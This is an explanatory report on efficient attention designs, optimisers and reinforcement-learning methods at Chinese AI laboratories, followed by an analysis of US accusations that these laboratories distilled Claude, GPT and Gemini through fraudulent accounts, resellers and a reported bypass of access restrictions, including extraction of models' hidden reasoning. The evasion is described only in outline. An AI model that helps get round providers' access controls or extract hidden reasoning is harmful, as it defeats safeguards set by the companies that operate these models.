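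Alibaba used this rule in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth is a form of ordinary attention, because the matrix is worse than attention at finding an exact earlier passage (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Qwen3-Next could handle 262,000 tokens without special adjustments, compared with 32,000 for the largest Qwen3 model. Alibaba brought the design into its main series with Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

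Alibaba reported that the base model of Qwen3-Next performed at least as well as the older Qwen3-32B with less than a tenth of the training compute. Little of that saving can be due to Gated DeltaNet, because Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion parameters for each token while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion, and that difference alone would cut the computation about tenfold.

### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot's version changes one part of the formula. In Gated DeltaNet a single number fades the whole matrix of a head. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replace it with a list of numbers, one for each row of the matrix, which they call channels:

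S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Suppose a tiny matrix has two channels that hold the values 5 and 3. A new token has a key that points entirely at the first channel, a value of 8, and β = 0.5. The plain delta rule adds half the difference between 8 and 5 to the first channel, which gives 6.5 and 3. Gated DeltaNet with α = 0.9 first shrinks both channels, to 4.5 and 2.7, and after the same kind of update ends with 6.25 and 2.7. Kimi Delta Attention can halve the first channel before the update and leave the second alone, ending with 5.25 and 3. This lets a model keep a character's name for the length of a novel in some channels and use others for the current sentence.

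Moonshot first tested this on small artificial tasks, such as repeating a random sequence backwards and keeping track of 64 separate stacks of items. Its method did best on all three tasks and learned two of them much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot then trained three versions of a 48-billion-parameter model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, *Kimi Linear* reports scores of 47.2 for the version with DeepSeek's latent attention throughout, 47.9 for the version with Gated DeltaNet in most layers, and 51.0 for Moonshot's own. This is a better comparison than Alibaba's because only the attention differs, but Moonshot ran it itself, and luck can account for part of a three-point gap between single training runs.

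The company also varied the proportion of linear layers and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. *Kimi Linear* reports 5.77 with full attention only, 5.65 with three linear layers to one full layer, 5.70 with seven to one and 5.82 with fifteen to one. The fifteen-to-one mix therefore did worse than full attention alone. The differences are small, since going from 5.77 to 5.65 lowers the average penalty by only 0.02. The gains in efficiency are much larger. With the three-to-one mix, three-quarters of the layers no longer need a growing cache, and Moonshot measured up to six times the output speed with a million tokens of context.

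For Kimi K3, Moonshot changed how the fading works. The training software processes 16 tokens at a time and has to divide by the product of their fading factors. If a channel has faded almost to nothing, the result is too large for the chip's number format. The earlier model avoided this with a slow special procedure. In K3, no factor can fall below e^−5, about 0.007. The product over 16 tokens therefore stays above e^−80, and its inverse stays below about 5 × 10³⁴, which fits the format. This lets the chip use its fast matrix units for the whole calculation. In the study notes *Kimi K3*, Diogenes lists this change among three things worth knowing about the model and remarks that "only the range of one quantity" changed. An engineer would be unlikely to find such a fix without running the software at scale and looking for what slowed it down.

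Linear attention also has a drawback: it can use more memory in short conversations. codepointer calculates in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's matrices take up about 222 megabytes for every conversation, however short it is. So below roughly 3,000 tokens, K3 uses more memory than it would with latent attention in every layer.

### MiniMax's two changes of course

MiniMax had committed itself to linear attention before either of them. MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, has 456 billion parameters and uses a kind called lightning attention in seven of every eight layers. Its update is simpler than the ones above:

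S_t = λ S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The fading factor λ is fixed for each head, so the model cannot forget selectively, and it never removes an old entry before writing a new one. MiniMax built its reasoning model M1 on this base in June 2025 and reported that M1 needed about a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens. Using less computation for long answers also lowered the cost of reinforcement learning, and MiniMax put chip rental for that stage at about $535,000.

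MiniMax dropped the whole approach in M2 four months later, mainly because it had found at larger scale that the approach was weak at connecting several facts. The company also listed practical obstacles, including caching. At each step, an AI agent resends nearly the same text with a little more at the end. With ordinary attention, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values for the unchanged part. A linear layer has only its current matrix, which the provider cannot wind back to an earlier point, so the software has to save copies along the way. Linear attention also needed higher numerical precision and did not work well with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check.

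M2 came out in the same week as *Kimi Linear*, which claimed that a mostly linear model could beat full attention. The two findings can be reconciled, because lightning attention lacks the delta rule and Moonshot's test model was about a tenth of the size of MiniMax's. Moonshot also ran into the caching problem and solved it. According to its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company contributed its solution to the vLLM software and serves more than 90 per cent of the input in coding work from cache.

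MiniMax still used full attention in M2.5, from February 2026, but switched to a new sparse attention mechanism for M3. That fits its earlier diagnosis quite well, because a sparse model keeps every token and can still look up an exact fact, whereas a linear one may have overwritten it. Other companies drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Ant Group, which owns the payment service Alipay, adopted lightning attention in its trillion-parameter Ling 2.5, also from February 2026, and combined it with DeepSeek's latent attention.

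MiniMax had pre-trained a very large model on one design and built a second product on it before abandoning the design and publishing its reasons. Changing course this way is expensive, and a company working from a stolen recipe would have had little cause to do it. Two of the Chinese laboratories also reached opposite decisions within days of each other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one hidden source was guiding their designs.

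### DeepSeek V4's compressed attention

DeepSeek has gone on storing the earlier text as a list, but has made the list much shorter. In V4, from April 2026, two kinds of layer alternate. The first, compressed sparse attention, merges every m tokens into one entry. Each entry is a weighted average,

c = w₁ ⊙ x₁ + w₂ ⊙ x₂ + …

where the x's are the tokens' vectors and the w's are learned weights, separate for each position in the vector (⊙ means multiplying position by position). The average covers 2m tokens, because neighbouring entries overlap. If m is 4, an entry summarises four tokens of its own and the four before them. DeepSeek's indexer then picks the most relevant entries, and the model reads only those.

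The second kind, heavily compressed attention, merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, 21 layers each select 512 entries, and 20 layers read a list with one entry for every 128 tokens, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a million tokens, that list has about 7,800 entries.

Compression creates a problem for the most recent text. When processing a token, the model cannot read the compressed entry that contains it, because that entry may also include later tokens. If the model could see those during training, it would learn to copy them instead of predicting them. V4 therefore keeps the latest tokens uncompressed and reads them separately.

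*DeepSeek-V4* reports the savings at a context of a million tokens. The large V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation that V3.2 needs for each new token and 10 per cent of the cache, even though it uses more parameters per token. V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the computation and 7 per cent of the cache. These are DeepSeek's estimates, but they follow largely from the design, and anyone with enough chips can check them because the weights and code are public.

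DeepSeek replaced its own attention mechanism within five months of releasing it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model with 40 layers, divided into an encoder and a decoder. Nearly all the layers use a second version of compressed sparse attention.

### Attention residuals and 896 experts

Moonshot changed two other parts of the model in Kimi K3. One is the residual connection, whose running total dilutes the contribution of any one layer in a deep model. DeepSeek's hyper-connections keep several totals in parallel, whereas Moonshot lets each layer choose which earlier outputs to read:

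x = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The b's are earlier outputs, and the weights a add up to 1 and depend on the token. The method is called attention residuals because it applies attention to layers instead of words. Keeping the output of every layer would take too much memory, so K3 sums the outputs in groups of layers and applies the weights to the group sums. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes eight groups of twelve layers.

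*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that, in Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched an ordinary one while using 20 per cent less training computation. Outside confirmation was slow. To compare its own variant with Moonshot's in May, *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) used a version rebuilt from the written description, because Moonshot had not published its code.

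The other change is an increase in the number of experts, from 384 in K2, which used 8 for each token, to 896 in K3, which uses 16. To limit the computation this requires, Moonshot halves the length of the vector before sending it to the experts, which also halves the traffic between chips. But the work is harder to share evenly among 896 experts. DeepSeek's method adjusts each expert's bias up or down by 0.001 after every step, whether the expert is slightly or badly overloaded.

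K3 calculates the right bias directly, a method Moonshot calls quantile balancing. Suppose an expert should receive two tokens, and five tokens have scores that differ from the score needed to reach it by 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, −0.02 and −0.10. Three would get in. Setting the bias to −0.05, the negative of the third-highest margin, leaves exactly two above zero. DeepSeek's rule would take about 50 steps to get there, by which time the scores would have changed. The idea was already known before K3 came out, since *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites a test of it on a 32-billion-parameter model from three months earlier, in April.

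Moonshot AI says that all of this, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so K3's recipe should reach a given level of quality with about 40 per cent of the computation. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines the effects of the designs and the data. If attention residuals contribute a factor of 1.25 and the factors multiply, the remaining factor is 2, and Moonshot has not said how much of that comes from better data.

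### Muon and MuonClip

For a matrix of weights, the change M that an optimiser starts from can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains their strengths. A few directions usually dominate. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so a direction with strength 0.1 counts as much as one with strength 10. The model then learns more from patterns that are rare in the text.

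The American programmer Keller Jordan and several colleagues introduced Muon in a blog post in 2024, on small models. Moonshot adapted it to large ones in early 2025 and then had to deal with the runaway attention scores in the trials for K2. Its remedy, QK-Clip, works on one attention head at a time. After each update, the program looks up the head's highest score, S_max. If this exceeds a limit τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the program multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by

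√(τ / S_max)

If a head's highest score is 400, the rule halves its query and key weights. Since a score is the product of a query and a key, the highest score falls to a quarter, or 100. The rule leaves heads with normal scores unchanged. Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and this rule MuonClip.

The evidence for the rule is the loss curve in *Kimi K2*, which has no spikes even though Moonshot plotted it without smoothing. The highest scores stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30 per cent of training and then fell by themselves, so *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) calls the rule "self-deactivating". A spike can force a laboratory to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat days of work, so a smooth run saves a good deal of money. The smooth run does not show that Muon is better than the alternatives, because DeepSeek trained V3 with the standard optimiser and did not need to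 go back either.

DeepSeek's later decision is better evidence. It switched to Muon for V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits both Jordan's group and Moonshot. It did not need QK-Clip, because V4's compressed entries allow it to rescale queries and keys directly before they meet. DeepSeek also improved the arithmetic. Computing UVᵀ exactly would take too long, so Muon applies a short formula repeatedly, which pushes every strength x towards 1:

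x → ax + bx³ + cx⁵

The usual values of a, b and c are fast but imprecise, and turn a strength of exactly 1 into 0.70. DeepSeek uses them for eight rounds, then switches to 2, −1.5 and 0.5 for the last two, which keep a strength of 1 at 1. Moonshot applies Muon to each attention head separately in K3, as Zhipu had done in GLM-5 five months earlier. Two competitors adopted Muon after testing it, and they had reason to judge it more strictly than the company that announced it, because they were committing their own chips.

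### What GRPO, GSPO and CISPO clip

In reinforcement learning, a laboratory usually has the model write a large batch of answers and then updates it several times on that batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. For every token, the program therefore computes a ratio:

r = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

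If r is far from 1, the token poorly represents what the model would now do, and learning from it can destabilize training. DeepSeek's GRPO, the baseline for most Chinese laboratories, handles each token separately. For a correct answer, it typically ignores a token once its r exceeds 1.2.

Alibaba's GSPO, published in July 2025, looks at the answer as a whole. It multiplies the ratios of all n tokens and takes the nth root:

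s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

GSPO ignores the entire answer if s goes outside a very narrow range, which had an upper limit of 1.0004 in Alibaba's experiments. MiniMax's CISPO, from the M1 report of June 2025, lets every token contribute but caps each token's weight.

The difference shows up in a correct answer of 4,000 tokens that contains the word "wait" once, where the model stops to check its work. Suppose the probability of "wait" has risen from 1 to 3 per cent, so r = 3 for that word, and every other ratio is exactly 1. Then s is 3^(1/4000), or about 1.00027. With two such words, s is about 1.00055.

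| Method | One "wait" | Two |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Ignores "wait", uses the other 3,999 tokens | Ignores both, uses the other 3,998 |
| GSPO | Uses all 4,000 tokens | Ignores the whole answer |
| CISPO | Uses all 4,000, with a limit on the weight of "wait" | Uses all 4,000, with a limit on both |

MiniMax noticed that its base model rarely produced words such as "wait" and "however", which often marked points where the reasoning changed direction. The probability ratios of these words jumped after the first update, so the usual clipping excluded them from later updates. In a test on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, MiniMax's CISPO reached the same mathematics score as DAPO, a refinement of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, in half as many steps.

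Alibaba faced a different problem, which was that a single update to a mixture-of-experts model can change which experts handle a token. Alibaba found that about 10 per cent of the experts changed for the same answer, which made the ratios for individual tokens fluctuate erratically. GSPO reduces this fluctuation by averaging over the whole answer. In Alibaba's test, GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster.

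Two laboratories found different faults in the same published formula within six weeks of each other, each by studying its own training runs. In October 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities published a comparison of reinforcement-learning methods, which took more than 400,000 chip hours. The two laboratories' methods, CISPO and GSPO, both clearly beat DAPO, and the researchers chose CISPO for their recommended recipe. DeepSeek kept using GRPO. For V4, it used the method to train a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then trained a single model on the specialists' output.

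### Zhipu's training system

Zhipu's best-documented work on reinforcement learning concerns the software that runs the training formula. Most attempts at a mathematics problem take a model a similar time, but when it practises repairing software, one attempt may take ten minutes and another an hour. Suppose 64 attempts run side by side, 63 of them for ten minutes and one for an hour. If the system waits for the last one before it updates the model, it uses only 18 per cent of its capacity during that hour.

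In 2025, Zhipu and Tsinghua University released slime, a training system that can split the chips into two groups. One group keeps producing attempts while the other updates the model with whichever attempts have finished and periodically sends over the new weights. Zhipu's report on GLM-5 describes running agentic training entirely this way.

A long attempt may therefore begin under one version of the model and end under a later one, which makes r difficult to compute because several versions of the model produced the answer. Zhipu records the probability of each token when the model produces it, uses that as the denominator, and leaves out tokens whose ratio has moved too far in either direction. It also discards attempts that began too many versions ago. Zhipu passes tokens rather than text between the two groups of chips, because text would have to be split into tokens again and the splits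 could fall in different places, so the recorded probabilities would no longer match.

Moonshot built a comparable system for K3, which practised in 51 million small virtual computers over the course of training, according to codepointer. Both companies have published much of the code. Distillation doesn't help with this kind of work, because a laboratory could have a million of Claude's answers and still be unable to keep thousands of chips busy on hour-long tasks.

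### Where the ideas began

Much of the theory came from elsewhere, often the United States. Yang was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she published Gated DeltaNet, and her two co-authors were at Nvidia. The delta rule dates from 1960, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had brought it into language models by 2021. Gated DeltaNet also builds on Mamba, a 2023 design by Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao of Princeton. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that ideas developed largely in academia had reached frontier models in under two years.

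Anyone could use them. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built a version of its Olmo model with Gated DeltaNet, and Nvidia's Nemotron models use a design closer to Mamba. Moonshot had a particularly direct connection to the earlier work, since Yang co-wrote *Kimi Linear*, as did Jiacheng You, who had worked on the original Muon.

The Chinese laboratories' own additions vary. Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet almost unchanged. Its own contribution was a learned gate in the fourth layer that can turn down the output of ordinary attention. Alibaba's paper on this gate won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, and Moonshot uses a similar gate in K3. Moonshot also made a substantive change to the delta rule and a further one to make it fast. DeepSeek's compressed attention extends its own earlier work, and CISPO and GSPO came from the companies that use them.

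Most of these are improvements to known ideas, as most progress at American laboratories also seems to be from the outside. The Chinese laboratories can evidently do original engineering research. Here the number of laboratories is part of the evidence, because they came up with different solutions and each had to make its own work. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so little about their current designs that outsiders can't tell whether they had found the same things earlier, or whether the Chinese laboratories are ahead of them in this respect or a year behind.

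### How much the designs explain

An efficient design works like a larger supply of chips, but its effect is easy to overestimate. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, while K2 used about 33 billion. If Moonshot trained both on the same amount of text, K3 took 3.2 times as much computation. Combined with the claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, that gives K3 8 times K2's effective computation. Measured in doublings, more than half of that increase comes from the extra computation rather than the more efficient design.

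Comparisons between laboratories support the same conclusion. MiniMax's M2.5, which has plain attention and 230 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than GLM-5 on a well-known programming test, although GLM-5 had DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention and was more than three times as large. GLM-5 scored higher on the broader Artificial Analysis index. Raschka thinks GLM-5 improved on its predecessor probably in large part because it had twice as many parameters. DeepSeek has perhaps the most inventive attention designs, yet it judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning, and V4.1-Flash only ties with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on the autumn index.

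The clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, from February 2026. It has the same architecture as Qwen3-Next and starts from the same pre-trained weights, which Alibaba only trained further for programming. It uses 3 billion parameters per token, yet on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, it scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and beat DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which use more than ten times as many. Because its attention and experts are the same as Qwen3-Next's, its improvement over that model came from examples, practice tasks and grading, all of which another company's model can supply.

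## The accusations that Chinese laboratories trained on American models' answers

American companies and officials have accused all five laboratories of taking such material from American models without permission. The accusations began with DeepSeek. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface as early as 2024. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

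On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and used intermediaries to get round its restrictions. Google reported that attempts to distil its Gemini models had increased over the past year. On 23 February Anthropic published counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

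Later accusations named more laboratories. In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the five laboratories and StepFun in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, named the five, Xiaomi and SenseTime, an older Chinese company best known for image recognition. On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about Moonshot.

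The table counts exchanges, each of which is a request to a model and its reply.

| Accuser | Date (2026) | Laboratory | Exchanges counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, memo to Congress | 12 February | DeepSeek | No count | Not stated |
| Anthropic | 23 February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated |
| | | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated |
| | | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated |
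| Anthropic, letter to lawmakers | June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | 8 September | The five and StepFun | "Millions", all together | Since late 2024 |
| Anthropic | September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| | | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| | | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| | | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
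| | | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| | | SenseTime, MiniMax | No count | Not stated |
| OpenAI | 30 September | Moonshot, in part | About 16,000 | 24 and 25 July |

### Reading the counts

Adding these figures up would be misleading, because Anthropic's June letter and its September report both cover Alibaba's traffic from 1 May to 5 June, and the periods in the table range from two days to more than a year and a half. Moonshot's total in the September report is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over 14 days, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 a day over its period. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose those 14 days for DeepSeek, so they may have been unusually busy.

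An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu made over three million exchanges in ten days of June, mostly to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say how many, or whether the total of 23 million includes the ones Moonshot didn't keep.

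The two figures for Alibaba imply a steep rise. If the June letter counted everything up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came afterwards, or about 2.2 million a day until the end of July. That rate is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. The increase may also reflect Anthropic's later discovery that more of the spring traffic was Alibaba's.

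Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Qwen3.5 came out in February, and Qwen3.7 Max was in published rankings by 7 June. Unless the June letter left out many earlier exchanges, most of those in the largest count on record came too late for the Qwen models already out by then and could only have helped later ones.

### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese customers buy access from resellers who open accounts elsewhere, often under false identities. Most of these customers have nothing to do with distillation. Uren lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among them, and reports that they pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Some resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell their customers' conversations to model developers. Because resellers serve such a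 mix of customers, an American company that notices suspicious traffic from a reseller still has to work out who sent it.

In its February report, Anthropic attributed the accounts to three laboratories based on network addresses, data attached to the requests, and the computer systems the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions.

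If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it is good evidence of who used the accounts but weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, because engineers at an AI company may also use Claude for ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's staff used Claude to develop internal software. The case against SenseTime is more direct because, according to Anthropic, the company bought other people's conversations with Claude, then used Claude to write the software that prepared those conversations for training and to monitor the training runs.

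Anthropic's September case against MiniMax is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to collect conversations for training. A company might also resell access simply to make money. MiniMax's alleged conduct in February makes Anthropic's interpretation more likely, but Anthropic's report gives no count of conversations collected this way.

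OpenAI made a narrower claim about Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the 16,000 requests came from over 4,000 users, and that OpenAI was not sure whether a single actor was behind them all. OpenAI later found related activity among more than 15,000 users, but it linked only a core group to people associated with Moonshot. It did not say how many attempts succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

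### What outsiders can check

The accusers' logs and the laboratories' training data could settle the matter, but nobody had independently published either as of 30 October, according to IBTimes UK. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that Anthropic's February report was the most detailed of those from the three leading American companies. Even that report contains only totals and descriptions.

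The accusers also have a lot at stake. They compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted that the February accusation came while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for stricter controls and shortly before DeepSeek was due to release V4. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

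Those share sales also give a company a reason not to invent accusations, because it has little to gain from telling investors that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts got past its defences. A false accusation against Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, could also lead to an expensive lawsuit. Invention therefore seems unlikely. Exaggeration is a more realistic worry, for example if a company counts every request from a laboratory's accounts as distillation.

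Agreement among several accusers is weaker evidence than it looks because the accusers are not fully independent of one another, and the same is true of success among several laboratories. Anthropic relied partly on what other companies had seen, and by June OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together against distillation. Anthropic also gives its findings to the authorities, so the agencies' advisory is probably based in part on the companies' own records. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but the advisory's passages on the individual laboratories do not identify the source of the information.

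Some of the advisory's claims conflict with public release dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Only some of the GPT-4 models on the list were available when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year, so the list could still be correct if the advisory's dates are wrong. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

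The advisory also claims that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and temporary American export controls kept customers from using it for part of that time. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Either the agencies know something that Anthropic left out, or one of the accounts is wrong.

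The best outside evidence comes from a paper that eight researchers from seven institutions published in August. In early July they extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, but they could no longer do so after the companies responded to their report. This confirms that such extraction was possible in the month when OpenAI says it happened. According to the technology site The Stack, the paper also suggested that Moonshot may have obtained such reasoning, and implicated Zhipu's GLM-5.2. This evidence is only suggestive and concerns two laboratories, but the researchers don't sell a competing model.

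### The replies

The laboratories have said little in public. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied when Latent Space wrote about the accusation. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published an article on the June letter. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, but a laboratory could say the same of a model trained partly on Claude's answers. Moonshot had not publicly answered OpenAI's September accusation when The Register covered it, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema”*.

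Chinese officials have said more. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on 24 April that the American allegations were "groundless" and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. In July the Chinese government described American threats of sanctions as "technological bullying". But in the talks at Chengdu that month, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, an argument that can be made even if the allegations are true.

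The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic named SenseTime itself less than three months later. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States has used the issue to align Congress with the executive. That may well be true, but it doesn't affect whether the laboratories did what Anthropic says.

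Other critics call the complaint hypocritical. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had used their books without permission to train Claude. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, brought up such settlements in February and called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. The charge of hypocrisy is fair enough, but it does not make the accusations less likely to be true.

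Some Americans in the industry have been cautious as well. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman would not confirm that Moonshot had used OpenAI's models in this way, because he thought it was too soon to judge. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American companies use them.

### The American government's response

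The White House adopted the companies' position on 23 April. A memorandum from its Office of Science and Technology Policy said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The government promised to share information, help companies develop defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. Uren was unimpressed, noting that the government had committed only to exploring measures.

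Trade policy has limited what the US government can do. Reuters reported in mid-June that the government had been about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models.

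The September advisory alleged more than the April memorandum. It named companies, said that they probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The agencies infer the central role of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale measures how much the laboratories took, not how much their models improved as a result. The agencies addressed their main recommendations to American AI companies, advising them to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share what they learn.

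No court has tested these accusations. Just Security recommends that the American government add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, where Zhipu has been since January 2025 for its alleged help to the Chinese military. A listing requires only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. In a trade-secret case, a court would have to decide whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Prosecutors could instead charge people with using fraudulent accounts to gain access to the models, but they would have little hope of enforcing an indictment against anyone in China.

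### Eight names and one grey market

The advisory and Anthropic's September report each name all five laboratories, and together they name eight Chinese companies. That fits widespread extraction better than extraction that benefited only a few. It doesn't rule out theft, because a laboratory with stolen weights could also distil. But widespread distillation could explain the five laboratories' success even if none of them stole weights.

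Some of the help may have come through the same accounts. Anthropic found that accounts Alibaba was using also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers can also sell the same saved conversations to several laboratories. The accusations make it very likely that a shared route like the one in the earlier worked example exists, but the logs cannot show how much it improved each laboratory's chances.

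The accusations do much less to show whether the laboratories' capability comes from distilling American models or from China's own broad capacity. A capable laboratory would also distil if the answers were cheap and its rivals were using them. xAI distilled even though it is an American company that can buy advanced chips freely. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Washington think tank report that treats distillation as a security threat, accepts that China has the talent, energy and data to rival American developers. Access to American models' answers was also clearly not enough by itself. SenseTime and StepFun are among the eight accused companies, and neither was within ten points of the leader in June 2026.

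The absence of an accusation also doesn't show that a laboratory trained without American models' answers. Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba or Zhipu in February, but by September Alibaba had by far the largest count.

Most of the exchanges that Anthropic has counted date from May to July 2026, when the best Chinese models were already within months of the frontier. The evidence for the period when the laboratories first got close consists of Anthropic's much smaller February totals, which give no dates for the exchanges, and the advisory's list for DeepSeek, which gives impossible dates. The public record is therefore better evidence of how the laboratories have tried to keep up than of how they first caught up.

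## How much of the capability distillation can explain

If the accusations are broadly true, several Chinese laboratories have millions of Claude's answers. How much these answers help depends on the laboratories' other resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, points out that a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can get and partly on the computing power available to train on them.

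The exchanges contain little text by the standards of pre-training. At 5,000 tokens per answer, which is only a guess, the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic counted for Moonshot in February would contain 17 billion tokens. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on about 900 times as many. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about a twentieth of K2's training text.

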